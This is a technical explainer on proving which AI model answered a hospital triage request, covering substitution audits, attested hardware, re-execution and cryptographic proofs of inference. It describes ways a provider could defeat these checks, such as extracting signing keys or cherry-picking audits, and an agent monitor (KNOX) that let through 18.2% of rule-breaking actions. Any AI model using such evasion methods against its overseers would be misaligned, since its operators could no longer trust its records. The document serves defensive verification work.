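A rejection can also be a false alarm, even when the test works as designed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 services use a substitute and that the test catches all ten. At a false-accusation rate of 5%, it will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only 17% of the flagged services use a substitute. If the auditor repeats the test with fresh samples and keeps only the services flagged twice, that share rises to about 80%. The auditor should therefore repeat the test before asking for the vendor's internal records.

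A pass is weaker evidence, because it means only that the auditor found no difference on these prompts with this many samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to companies that resell access to other firms' models. The test flagged the services that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that the test does not certify faithful service, because it compares only the samples collected. A test with a power of 77.4% would miss nearly a quarter of the differences it was designed to find.

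A hospital that tests every week needs to control the number of false alarms. At 5% per test, an honest service would fail two or three times a year. Lu and colleagues offer a way to combine successive audits by multiplying a running total after each one. In one version, the multiplier is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}},$$

where $p$ is the audit's p-value. The total starts at 1, and the auditor rejects the claim when it reaches 20. Two audits with $p = 0.01$ each multiply it by 5, which gives 25 and a rejection. An audit with $p = 0.5$ reduces the total by about 30%. The probability of ever falsely accusing an honest provider stays at or below 5%, however long the testing continues, provided that each round uses fresh audit and calibration data.

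### Many answers and one answer

Regular tests of this kind can support a claim about the triage assistant's answers as a group. If the hospital passes well-designed audits every week, the assessor can conclude that a large, lasting substitution was unlikely during that period. The assessor should also state how large a change the tests could have detected. Repeating the original benchmark, as the FDA has suggested for medical devices, is still worthwhile because even an approved model can do badly when the mix of patients changes.

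The family's complaint concerns a single answer from three months ago. The assessor can't collect new samples from the server as it was that day, and even an audit from the same afternoon would have examined other requests. If an unapproved model handled one randomly chosen request in every 50,000, an audit of 1,100 requests would have only a 2.2% chance of reaching that model. With a 5% allowance for false accusations, even a perfect analysis of the answers would have at most a 7.2% chance of detecting the problem.

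The disputed answer is itself a sample, but a very small one. Suppose the approved model gives level 4 for this note 40% of the time and the wrong server gives it 70% of the time. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server that day, then seeing level 4 raises the probability that this request was among them to

$$\frac{0.008 \times 0.7}{0.008 \times 0.7 + 0.992 \times 0.4} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The assessor would still be almost 99% sure that the approved model gave the answer, but only because misrouting was rare, and the vendor would have to supply the 0.8% figure. A longer answer would provide more evidence, since someone with the approved weights could calculate the probability of each token. When the answer is a single digit that both models often produce, no statistical test can establish which model answered the nurse.

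## Recording the state with attested hardware

Test results cannot settle the dispute, so the assessor needs a record that the hospital's administrators could not have forged, showing what the server had in memory at 14:02. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner, can supply this record through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of the software it loaded.

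Intel makes two kinds of attested hardware: SGX, which protects a single program, called an enclave, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system, so most programs run inside it unchanged. A 70-billion-parameter model also needs GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a matching protected mode. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both support such GPUs.

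### From start-up to signature

Suppose the hospital runs the triage assistant on a machine of this kind and a verifier wants to check it live. The procedure, which is close to PAL\*M's, has seven steps:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine in protected mode and hashes its initial software. The GPU starts in its own protected mode, opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine and signs a report on its firmware and settings.
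2. Software inside the virtual machine hashes each further program as it loads it, and adds the hash to a register in the protected area.
3. The serving software copies the model's weights into protected memory and hashes that copy.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, the fresh random number that rules out old recordings.
5. The server answers the request. It then hashes the request, the answer, the nonce and the other details of the calculation together, and passes the result to the processor.
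6. The hardware combines this result with its own measurements of the software and signs everything with a key that the machine's owner cannot read.
7. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

The register in step 2 works like a hash chain. Software can extend it but cannot overwrite it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h_{\text{file}})$$

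If an engineer loads an extra library at noon, nothing short of a restart will return the register to its morning value.

After step 3, an administrator cannot change the copy of the weights in protected memory by swapping the file on the disk. If the serving software converts the weights to 4 bits after hashing them, the software's measurement can reveal this, but only if somebody has read the code of the program it identifies.

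### What one signature has to cover

A single signature has to cover all the details, because separate signatures on the approved weights and on the answer could come from different servers and so would not settle the dispute.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give a formula that does this for one answer:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\pi,\, \sigma_{\text{in}},\, \sigma_M,\, y),\; n\big)$$

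Here $\pi$ is the system prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ is a signed hash of the input, $\sigma_M$ is a signed hash of the weights and any adapter, $y$ is the answer, $n$ is the nonce and $k$ is the protected key. The machine's attestation adds measurements of the software and the GPU.

| Field | What the hospital could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| Nonce or request number | Present an old answer as a new one |
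| Measurement of the serving software | Run a program that reports false values for every other field |
| GPU's report | Run the model on an unprotected processor |
| Weights and adapters | Use another model |
| System prompt | Add a line against urgent ratings |
| Nurse's note | Attach the answer to a different patient |
| Answer | Change level 4 to level 3 |

The formula omits the tokenizer, temperature, random seed and batch size. The hospital can add them to the hash or write them into the serving software, where any change to them alters the software's measurement.

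Most of the proof depends on the serving software, because it computes the hashes of the prompt, the note and the answer. The approving body therefore has to read the software's source code, build it and register the resulting measurement. This is practical for an open-source server. A vendor that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish a commitment to it, and the verifier can check the signed hash against that commitment.

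The nonce needs some adapting because the assessor wasn't there when the record was made. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that a verifier publish random numbers with expiry times. If the approving body published a new number every hour, a record containing the 14:00 number could not have been made before 14:00. If the hospital also sent a hash of the record to an outsider that evening, this would show that the record existed by then.

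Within the hour, the hospital could still run the note several times and keep the answer it liked best. To limit this, Chantasantitam and colleagues propose that the verifier ask for proof of the whole conversation instead of one reply. A triage assistant gives single replies, so using the request number to fix the seed in advance suits it better.

### From classifiers to agents

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of several such systems, designed because outsiders have to take model cards on trust. In Laminator, an enclave measures a property of a model and signs the result, producing the first verifiable property cards. A card might give a test score together with hashes of the model and the test data. The paper also proposes the inference card, a signed record of the hashes of the model, the input and the output for one answer. Laminator ran on an ordinary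 processor without a GPU, and its largest model had 14.7 million parameters. The hospital's model has nearly 5,000 times as many.

PAL\*M applied the idea to language models in January 2026, using TDX and an H100. For each answer, it signs hashes of the query, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer, along with the GPU's report. It has no separate field for a system prompt, so an operator would have to include the prompt in the query.

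PAL\*M can also attest to the conversion of a model to fewer bits, which helps because a developer's signature does not cover the hospital's 4-bit files. It signs the hashes of the original and converted weights together. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the conversion took 813 seconds with these measurements and 774 without them. The approving body would still have to decide whether the 4-bit version was good enough for triage.

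*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) covers agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving one answer. The system is designed for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires member states to set up for testing AI. One model plans the task and lists the expected actions. Another carries them out, and a monitor blocks any action that isn't on the list. For every model call, the system hashes the weights, the prompt with its context, and the output. It records each action in a numbered hash chain, and a single hardware signature covers the entire record.

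KNOX also shows that proving a check took place does not prove its result was right. Its exact comparisons made no mistakes in the tests, but a language model judged whether actions complied with privacy law. With one of the three models tested, the monitor let through 18.2% of the disclosures that broke the rules. The attestation would still correctly show which model made each of those wrong judgments.

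### Certifying secret weights

All these systems identify a model by its hash. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, a matching hash shows only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). The vendor supplied the reference value, so the verifier has to trust the vendor about everything else.

Imamura's solution is to run the audit inside protected hardware as well. Applied to the triage assistant, it would work as follows:

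1. The approving body publishes an auditing program and its test settings, so that anyone can inspect them.
2. The vendor runs the program on its secret weights inside a trusted execution environment.
3. The hardware signs the hash of the weights, the settings and the test result together.
4. Later, an open-source server in another protected machine loads the weights and attests to their hash.
5. The verifier checks that the two hashes match, and concludes that the running weights are the ones that produced the test result.

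The approving body never sees the weights. This design has not yet been built for language models. Imamura's prototype only scanned a Python script for security faults inside an SGX enclave.

The method also lets a vendor run many audits and show only the ones it passed. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test. A vendor that tries 20 independent versions has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of at least one pass. Imamura therefore advises the parties who rely on such certificates to choose the test settings themselves. For triage, the approving body should also specify the test notes and the number of attempts.

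| System | What it attests | Tested on | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Data statistics, training, test scores, single answers | SGX; classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters | Expected to be small, except for single answers |
| PAL\*M | The same, plus conversions and conversations | TDX and H100; mainly language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 8-billion model: 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5 for one prompt, 256 instead of 227 for fifty |
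| KNOX | An agent's policy, model calls and actions | TDX and H100; acting models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | Under 1%, without start-up hashing or the protected mode itself |
| Attestable Audit | The result of an audit of secret code or weights | SGX; a security scan of Python code | Feasibility demonstration only |

Deployed services also use attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log. To protect the user's data, the phone sends a request only after checking that the server's attestation matches an entry in the log. A hospital that wanted evidence about a past answer would also need to obtain and keep a signature covering that answer.

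### The cost of each signature

In PAL\*M's figures for a single prompt, nearly all the extra time came from hashing the weights, which took 27 seconds. The hospital only has to hash its weights once, when the server starts. Hashing them for each of its 50,000 daily answers would take almost 16 days at 27 seconds each. At PAL\*M's speed, hashing 140 GB once would take a little over four minutes.

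Signing can also take a long time. PAL\*M needed 0.75 seconds to obtain the evidence from the processor and the GPU, which comes to more than ten hours for a day's 50,000 answers. Duddu and He describe a shortcut that KNOX also uses. The protected machine creates a signing key in memory, the hardware attests to that key once, and the machine then signs each record with it. In KNOX, each of these signatures took about 0.1 milliseconds, so 50,000 would take about five seconds.

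Duddu and He also arrange records in a hash tree, as in tamper-evident logs, and have the hardware sign only the top hash. If each record includes random data, a patient's family could check one answer without learning anything about other patients.

### The cost of the protected mode

The figures for KNOX and PAL\*M exclude the slowdown from running in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai measured that slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models with the protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs, which are from the generation after the H100.

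| Model and setup | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters at 4 bits, one GPU, patched software | Between −0.2% and 0.6% at 1 to 32 simultaneous requests |
| The same, with ten combinations of prompt and answer length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| 229 billion parameters, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| 229 billion parameters, eight GPUs | About 3% |

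The calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed. The delays came from the encrypted connections around it. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test the software sent roughly 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added

$$185 \times 12.3\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

and lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this by sending the commands as one bundle.

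The loss of 34% to 39% had a different cause. The standard software had to wait for each new token to travel back through the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated the loss by moving that transfer to a separate thread. A hospital using the unpatched software could need 64% more GPUs to do the same work. With the patch, it would need 7% more in the worst case they measured for the 72-billion-parameter model.

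Spreading a model over several GPUs adds encrypted traffic between them. With eight GPUs and answers of only 256 tokens, the loss rose to 14.4%. Triage answers are short, so the hospital should prefer a single GPU. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the model's 140 GB of 16-bit weights.

On the older H100, the performance overhead varies by model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users and a steady loss of capacity with two models, and recommends measuring each model instead of assuming one fixed percentage. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks that put the overhead below 7%.

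Protected mode could also change the assistant's answers slightly. It disables timing functions that serving software uses to choose the fastest method for each calculation, and it blocks one method of combining results from several GPUs. Using a different method for either step can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The approving body should test the assistant in the mode the hospital will use.

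### What the assessor still has to trust

A valid signature shows that a key certified by the chip maker signed the record. Intel and NVIDIA certify those keys, so if either company misused its certification system or lost control of it, a fake machine could look genuine. PAL\*M's prototype also checks the GPU's report through an online service that NVIDIA runs.

The assessor also has to trust the firmware, because this built-in software measures everything else. When researchers find a flaw in it, the chip maker issues an update and revokes the old version. Imamura notes that certificates from the old version then fail verification, and recommends repeating the audit on the updated machine. This works for a test of stored weights but helps less with the nurse's answer, since the new signature would only show what the model does now. The hospital should therefore store the chip maker's certificates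 and revocation lists with each day's records, so that the assessor can see what was valid at the time.

The measured code can also have errors. KNOX, for example, filters the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system. The signed record includes the list of permitted requests, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signature does not show that the software installed the filter. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to verify PAL\*M's exchange of messages. This verification rules out some design errors, but it assumes that the hardware works as described and that the keys stay secret.

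The assessor must also trust the source of the reference values. Intel and NVIDIA can supply values for their own firmware, but the approving body must publish the hashes of the weights it approved for triage and the measurement of the approved serving software.

### When the prover owns the machine

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that broke some of these assumptions. One team extracted signing keys from current processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to Imamura. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran. Intel and AMD, which makes a rival to TDX, replied that their products are not meant to protect against attacks that require physical access.

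PAL\*M and KNOX exclude physical attacks too, and Duddu and colleagues write that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers add defences. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about the cloud provider's software or staff working remotely, but much less so for the self-hosted hospital, which has a motive to cheat and keeps the machine in its own building.

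The chance of accepting a false claim is negligible while the key is secret, and close to 100% once the prover has it. The assessor cannot calculate where a particular hospital falls between these two. The evidence is still worth having, because faking it would take a deliberate and fairly skilled attack by someone at the hospital. Mistakes such as forgetting to update a version number or routing a request to the wrong server would not produce a false attestation.

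Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that carry out audits, and suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are hard for either side to enter. The same advice suits the triage server. A hospital that must keep the server on its premises can still limit the damage by sending the top hash of each day's records to an outsider. If the hospital extracted the key after the family complained, it could sign a new record for the disputed answer but couldn't insert it into a tree whose top hash the outsider already held, so it would have to have planned the fraud before the complaint.

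### How long a signature lasts

Hospitals often keep medical records for many years, and a dispute can begin long after the treatment. An attestation is useful then only if its signature is still secure. If someone later learned to derive private keys from public ones, they could forge attestations that appeared to date from years earlier.

A large enough quantum computer could be used to forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used kinds. In August 2024 NIST published its first standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A record signed with an older scheme could become forgeable while a hospital is still required to keep it.

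The hospital can protect its records before that happens. If an outsider already holds a hash of an attestation, someone who later breaks the signature scheme cannot replace that attestation with a backdated forgery, as long as the hash function remains secure. An archive can also sign the stored records again with a newer scheme. It has to do this before the older scheme becomes unsafe, because the new signature shows only that a record existed when the archive signed it.

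New chips will eventually need new signature schemes too, because the hospital cannot replace a key scheme built into the hardware. A buyer who expects to keep a server for five years should ask the manufacturer which schemes the server supports and whether firmware updates can change them.

### Request 8812 with attested hardware

Suppose the hospital that hosts its own model had set all this up before the nurse typed in her patient's complaint. The server started in protected mode that morning, hashed the weights and created a signing key. At 14:02 it answered request 8812 with level 4 and signed one record of the weights, adapters, system prompt, settings, seed, note and answer. That evening the hospital sent the day's top hash to an outside party.

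Three months later the assessor receives the record, the hardware's attestation of the key, and at most 16 hashes that connect the record to the top hash. The measurements match the approved software, weights and prompt. The hospital has deleted the chat under its 30-day rule, but the patient's file contains the note, the answer and the random data mixed into their hashes. The assessor recomputes those hashes, and they match too.

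Unlike the hospital's ordinary log, this record proves that the approved configuration produced level 4 for this note that day, provided that nobody extracted the machine's key. The hospital could in theory have shown the nurse another model's answer while running the approved model alongside it. But the approved model, with its seed fixed in advance, also gave level 4, so the substitution would not have changed what she saw.

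If request 8812 had gone to a different server by mistake, it would have no valid record. The approval rules should define in advance what a missing record means. Otherwise the hospital could discard inconvenient records and blame a technical fault.

In the vendor variant, the hospital can send its own nonce with each request, because the vendor now has to provide the proof. The vendor returns a signed record with the answer, and the hospital immediately checks and stores the record. The weights stay secret, and the approving body can compare their hash with the one from its audit. If the vendor rents its machines from an independent cloud company, the vendor's staff also have no easy physical access to the keys. The evidence could then be stronger than in the self-hosted variant, even though the hospital never sees the model.

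This depends on the vendor offering such records. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs on confidential inference as a sign that AI companies are exploring the technology. Very large models that need several servers may be harder to run this way, because NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the usual fast transfers between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of losing those transfers.

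Neither variant helps if nobody switched the protection on before the nurse asked her question. The assessor would then have to try to reproduce the answer from whatever inputs, settings and weights survive.

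## Checking an answer by repeating or proving the computation

Re-execution means running the same computation again to check a recorded result. If the hospital kept the nurse's note, the prompts, the settings and the weights, the assessor can use them to rerun the approved model and see whether it returns level 4. This works even if the hospital had no attested hardware at the time. But the same weights and the same note don't always produce the same numbers, so an honest hospital can fail the check.

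### How rounding changes an answer

The cause is the order in which a processor adds numbers. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights and activations, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so the processor has to round 257. Its two neighbours are equally close, and the usual rule then picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. As a result,

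$$(256 + 1) + 1 \to 256 + 1 \to 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \to 256 + 2 \to 258.$$

Such differences can change the triage level. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the network's score for level 3 is 16.125, and its score for level 4 is the sum of 16 and four contributions of 0.0625. If the software adds the contributions to 16 one at a time, each result is rounded back to 16, and level 3 scores higher. If it adds the four contributions together first, the total is 16.25, and level 4 scores higher.

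That is the outcome at temperature 0. At temperature 1, if only these two levels are possible, the probability of level 4 rises from 47% to 53%, so about one random draw in sixteen would give a different level. Real processors keep their running totals at higher precision and round to 16 bits less often, which makes such flips rarer than in the example but doesn't prevent them.

### Copying a processor's arithmetic

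The rounding follows fixed rules, though NVIDIA has published only some of them. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out the rest for matrix multiplication in *Hawkeye* (March 2026) by running small, carefully chosen sums on NVIDIA's processors and checking which digits remained in the results. The A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps 25 binary digits instead of 24.

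Suppose two of the first eight products are 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, one of the last eight is 0.01, and the rest are zero. By these rules, the A100 cancels the two large numbers in its first step and gets a total of 0.01. The H100 adds 0.01 in the same step as the large numbers. At that scale, 0.01 is smaller than the last digit the processor keeps, so the total is 0.

An ordinary processor (CPU) following the rules exactly reproduced all 100,000 random test matrix multiplications. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA GPU and three number formats, and the person repeating the calculation only had to know which GPU had run it. But language models also perform other operations, and Badash and colleagues left building their simulator into a whole model for future work.

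Cankaya's June 2026 program copies every rounding decision in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For one of the model's two main kinds of building block, every number matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the other kind, which handles attention (relating each token to earlier ones), all 71 million intermediate numbers matched on an input of 4,000 tokens. The program can also run all 36 layers in sequence.

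Repeating a computation bit for bit requires the exact weights and the details that Cankaya held fixed in the tests described earlier: the processor model, number format, software versions, batch size and how the work was split among processors. Of these, usually only the batch size changes while a server is running, as other requests arrive and finish, so the server has to record that one number for each token it writes. The hospital also has to record the random seed and temperature.

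Repeating the computation takes little time. Cankaya counts two operations per weight for each token and assumes a server CPU that sustains about 16 trillion operations a second. At that speed, running 1,000 tokens through 70 billion weights would take about nine seconds. Reproducing the GPU's rounding makes the work at least ten times slower, so the disputed answer would take a minute and a half or more. An assessor with the same model of GPU as the hospital doesn't need the emulator.

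### Keeping a server reproducible

Critics can object that this short list understates the engineering involved. "Software versions" alone covers NVIDIA's libraries, the code for attention and quantised weights, and the serving program. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, a model's internal numbers differed by 1% to 5%. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9, nothing changed on the A100. The hospital therefore can't tell from a version number whether an update matters, so it has to keep a complete copy of the software for every period in which it answered patients.

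Some servers read new notes and write answers in the same step, so they have to record the length of every request as well as the number of requests. The emulator covers only NVIDIA's processors and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. On processors of the H100's generation, inputs shorter than 250 tokens sometimes trigger proprietary routines that the emulator can't reproduce, and a triage note can easily be that short.

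Variation caused by routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order is simple to fix. When Cankaya switched on a different routine, the same quantised model gave identical results every time.

The objection is serious for a large vendor. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce one of their 2025 faults on a model they suspected it had affected. A hospital with one server and one model is in a much better position because it can freeze the software, store a copy and test every month that it still reproduces an old answer. It can also choose software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch size. One such system lost about 20% of its speed, while DeepSeek reports almost no loss with its own.

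Another response is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the activations that stays almost the same when only the rounding changes. Someone with the weights repeats the calculation and checks that the fingerprints are close. Badash and colleagues object that such methods lack formal guarantees and that a provider might hide a harmful change inside the tolerance. In triage, rounding alone can also turn a level 3 into a level 4. So if the repeat gives level 3 and the fingerprints are close, the assessor still can't tell whether rounding or something else produced the nurse's level 4.

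### What a match is worth

Even an exact repeat proves little if the assessor can compare only a single digit. Suppose a cheaper model agrees with the approved one on 80% of notes. If the cheaper model gave the disputed answer, the assessor's repeat on the approved model would still return the same level 80% of the time.

Comparing activations works much better, because two models that both choose level 4 will have different activations. The server doesn't have to store them all. Cankaya suggests keeping a 32-byte hash of one set from late in the calculation, such as the last layer's output for the last token, which depends on nearly everything before it. Different weights would change the hash, and so would most changes to the software or batch size.

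If the hospital sent this hash to an outsider on the evening of the answer, and the assessor gets the same hash by repeating the computation, then someone ran the approved configuration on this note that day. As with an attested record, the seed has to be fixed in advance.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can use re-execution to look for substitution without waiting for a complaint. If a fraction $p$ of answers comes from a substitute, then $k$ random checks find at least one with probability

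$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 300$, this is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for a vendor with a billion answers a day as for the triage assistant with 50,000.

The same 300 checks have a $300/50{,}000 = 0.6\%$ chance of including any particular answer. If 1% of a day's answers came from a substitute, the auditor would find about three of those 500. For a 95% chance of checking a particular answer, the auditor would have to check 47,500 answers.

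An assessor with a specific complaint can directly check the request it concerns, such as request 8812, instead of relying on chance to select it. This works only if the hospital kept the records needed to check every answer, including the 99.4% that no auditor looked at.

Random checks also fail if the hospital can predict them, so the auditor should choose the sample only after the hospital has committed to the day's records. Lim and Yong's system proves randomly selected pieces of a calculation. If the software derives the selection from the prover's commitments, a dishonest prover can fake some pieces, see which ones the software selects, and start again if any of the fakes are among them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a prover with a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection would need eight attempts on average, or a tenth of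 a second. To prevent this, the software can instead derive the selection from a random number that the auditor or a public source releases after the commitments are final.

### From re-execution to proof

Re-execution doesn't suit the vendor variant. As Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out, whoever repeats the calculation needs the weights, the full text and the random seed, and a customer of a closed model never has all three. A cryptographic proof lets the vendor do the work and the assessor check it without the weights. Its main steps are as follows:

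1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, which the approving body enters in its record of approved models.
2. Software expresses the network as a long list of equations between whole numbers. One equation might state that a certain activation is the sum of certain products.
3. The vendor runs the model on the nurse's note, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and produces a proof that they satisfy every equation.
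4. The assessor checks the proof against the commitment, the note and the answer. This takes far less work than running the model.

If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights or other hidden inputs, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Most of the work in a network consists of adding up products, so most of the proof consists of showing that sums of products are correct. Several of the recent systems do this with a method called sum-check. Suppose a tiny network has weights 2, 1, 3, 1 and activations 1, 4, 2, 5, and the vendor claims that

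$$2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 5 = 17.$$

Label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits $x_1$ and $x_2$. The following polynomials give the right weight and activation at each position:

$$W = 2 + x_1 - x_2 - x_1x_2, \qquad A = 1 + x_1 + 3x_2.$$

At position 10, for example, $W = 3$ and $A = 2$. The check then has three steps:

1. The vendor adds up the products for both values of $x_2$, leaving $x_1$ as an unknown $X$, and sends the result, $g_1(X) = X^2 + 4X + 6$. The assessor checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 6 + 11 = 17$.
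2. The assessor picks a random value for $x_1$, say 5, and calculates $g_1(5) = 51$. The vendor now has to justify 51, and sends $g_2(X) = 42 - 15X - 18X^2$, which is $W \cdot A$ with $x_1 = 5$. The assessor checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 42 + 9 = 51$.
3. The assessor picks a random value for $x_2$, say 3, and calculates $g_2(3) = -165$. The vendor reports $W(5,3) = -11$ and $A(5,3) = 15$, with a short proof that these values fit the committed weights and activations. Since $-11 \times 15 = -165$, the assessor accepts.

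If the vendor had claimed 18, it would have had to send a false $g_1$, because the true one gives 17. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two values at most, so the false one would almost certainly give the wrong result at a random value. The vendor would then have to defend another false number in the next round, and would finish with a false statement about numbers it had already committed to. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its random values from a set of about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so passing the check by luck is practically impossible.

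This takes more effort than simple addition for four products, but 8,192 products need only 13 rounds because each round halves the number of terms. The assessor doesn't have to be present, because software can derive the random values from a hash of everything the vendor has sent so far.

The whole-number arithmetic works modulo a prime, so it keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. In Sable the prime is 2,130,706,433, so 5 and 2,130,706,438 are treated as equal. A vendor could exploit this to prove a false sum, so Solberg adds limits that keep both sides of every equation below the prime. Functions such as exponentials have no simple equation of this kind, so the software looks up their values in a fixed table and proves that each lookup was correct.

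### Five proof systems from 2026

Researchers published working proof systems for language models throughout 2026. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. Anthropic introduced FlashProve on November 2 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and it has handled the largest model so far. Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is a separate project by an independent researcher.

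| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights | Computation covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (March) | GPT-2 Small, 0.12 billion parameters | About 14 minutes (projected) | About 83 KB | 22 ms for some parts; 3.4 s for others at the largest size measured | Yes | Whole-number version |
| Seal, Then Sample (September) | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 pieces | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s | No | Whole-number version, in part |
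| Sable (November) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No | Whole-number version |
| FlashProve (November) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 224 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s | Yes | Whole-number version |
| FlashProve-Next (November) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 s | 8 MiB | 10.1 ms | By design, with part of the proof unfinished | Random parts of the production run |

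The times come from different machines. The first two systems ran on CPUs and the other three mainly on GPUs, so the times don't show which design is faster.

NanoZK has by far the smallest proofs, but much of its result is projected. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, and the hospital's model has 8,192. Wang intends the system for decisions that can wait minutes, including medical ones, and not for live conversation.

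Lim and Yong tested a model as large as the hospital's. Checking a single disputed answer requires proving all 163 pieces, which would take roughly 11 hours at the same rate. The tests also used cryptographic parameters that the software generated on the spot. Whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs, so a real service would need parameters from a trusted public procedure.

Sable proves the entire calculation, with a soundness error of about $2^{-103}$. A proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving one disputed answer therefore costs little, but proving all 50,000 of the triage assistant's daily answers would cost about $3,200 a day at that length. Sable suits the self-hosted variant because the weights are already public. Solberg estimates that proofs of this type would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which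 the triage assistant would reach in ten hours.

### How FlashProve changes the cost

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU when it works on 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the speed falls to 17.4 tokens a second for a single request. At that speed, one triage answer would take about a minute.

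At the faster rate, six H100s could prove 50,000 answers a day of up to 1,024 tokens each. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model might need 22 H100s because it uses all its weights for every token, about four times as many as Maverick uses. That is expensive, but a large vendor could afford it. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, or 320 days of the triage assistant's work, based on figures from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

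Proving a computation still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Attested hardware adds far less overhead, usually slowing a well-configured server by a few percent. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the assessor can't trust the hardware, for instance because the party under examination owns the machine and could have extracted its signing key.

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text, and it doesn't cover random sampling, according to Solberg. This suits triage because the answer is a single digit and the hospital can set the temperature to 0. For a long report, FlashProve can instead check every token with a looser test, but a vendor could still cut the reply short undetected.

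Anthropic used the proof language Lean to verify the protocol's main guarantees by machine. The program that runs each day is separate software, and Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. An approving body would have to commission a review of the code before relying on it. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

The type of cryptography also matters for medical records that must last many years. Wang acknowledges that a quantum computer could break the mathematics behind NanoZK's proofs. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects these to resist such an attack.

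### The integer version and the production run

Four of the five systems prove the computation of a whole-number copy of the model, which gives some different answers from the original. In tests on ordinary text, Sable's copy chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's copy differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the hospital serves the original but proves the copy, then even when nobody has cheated, the proof may give level 3 where the nurse saw level 4.

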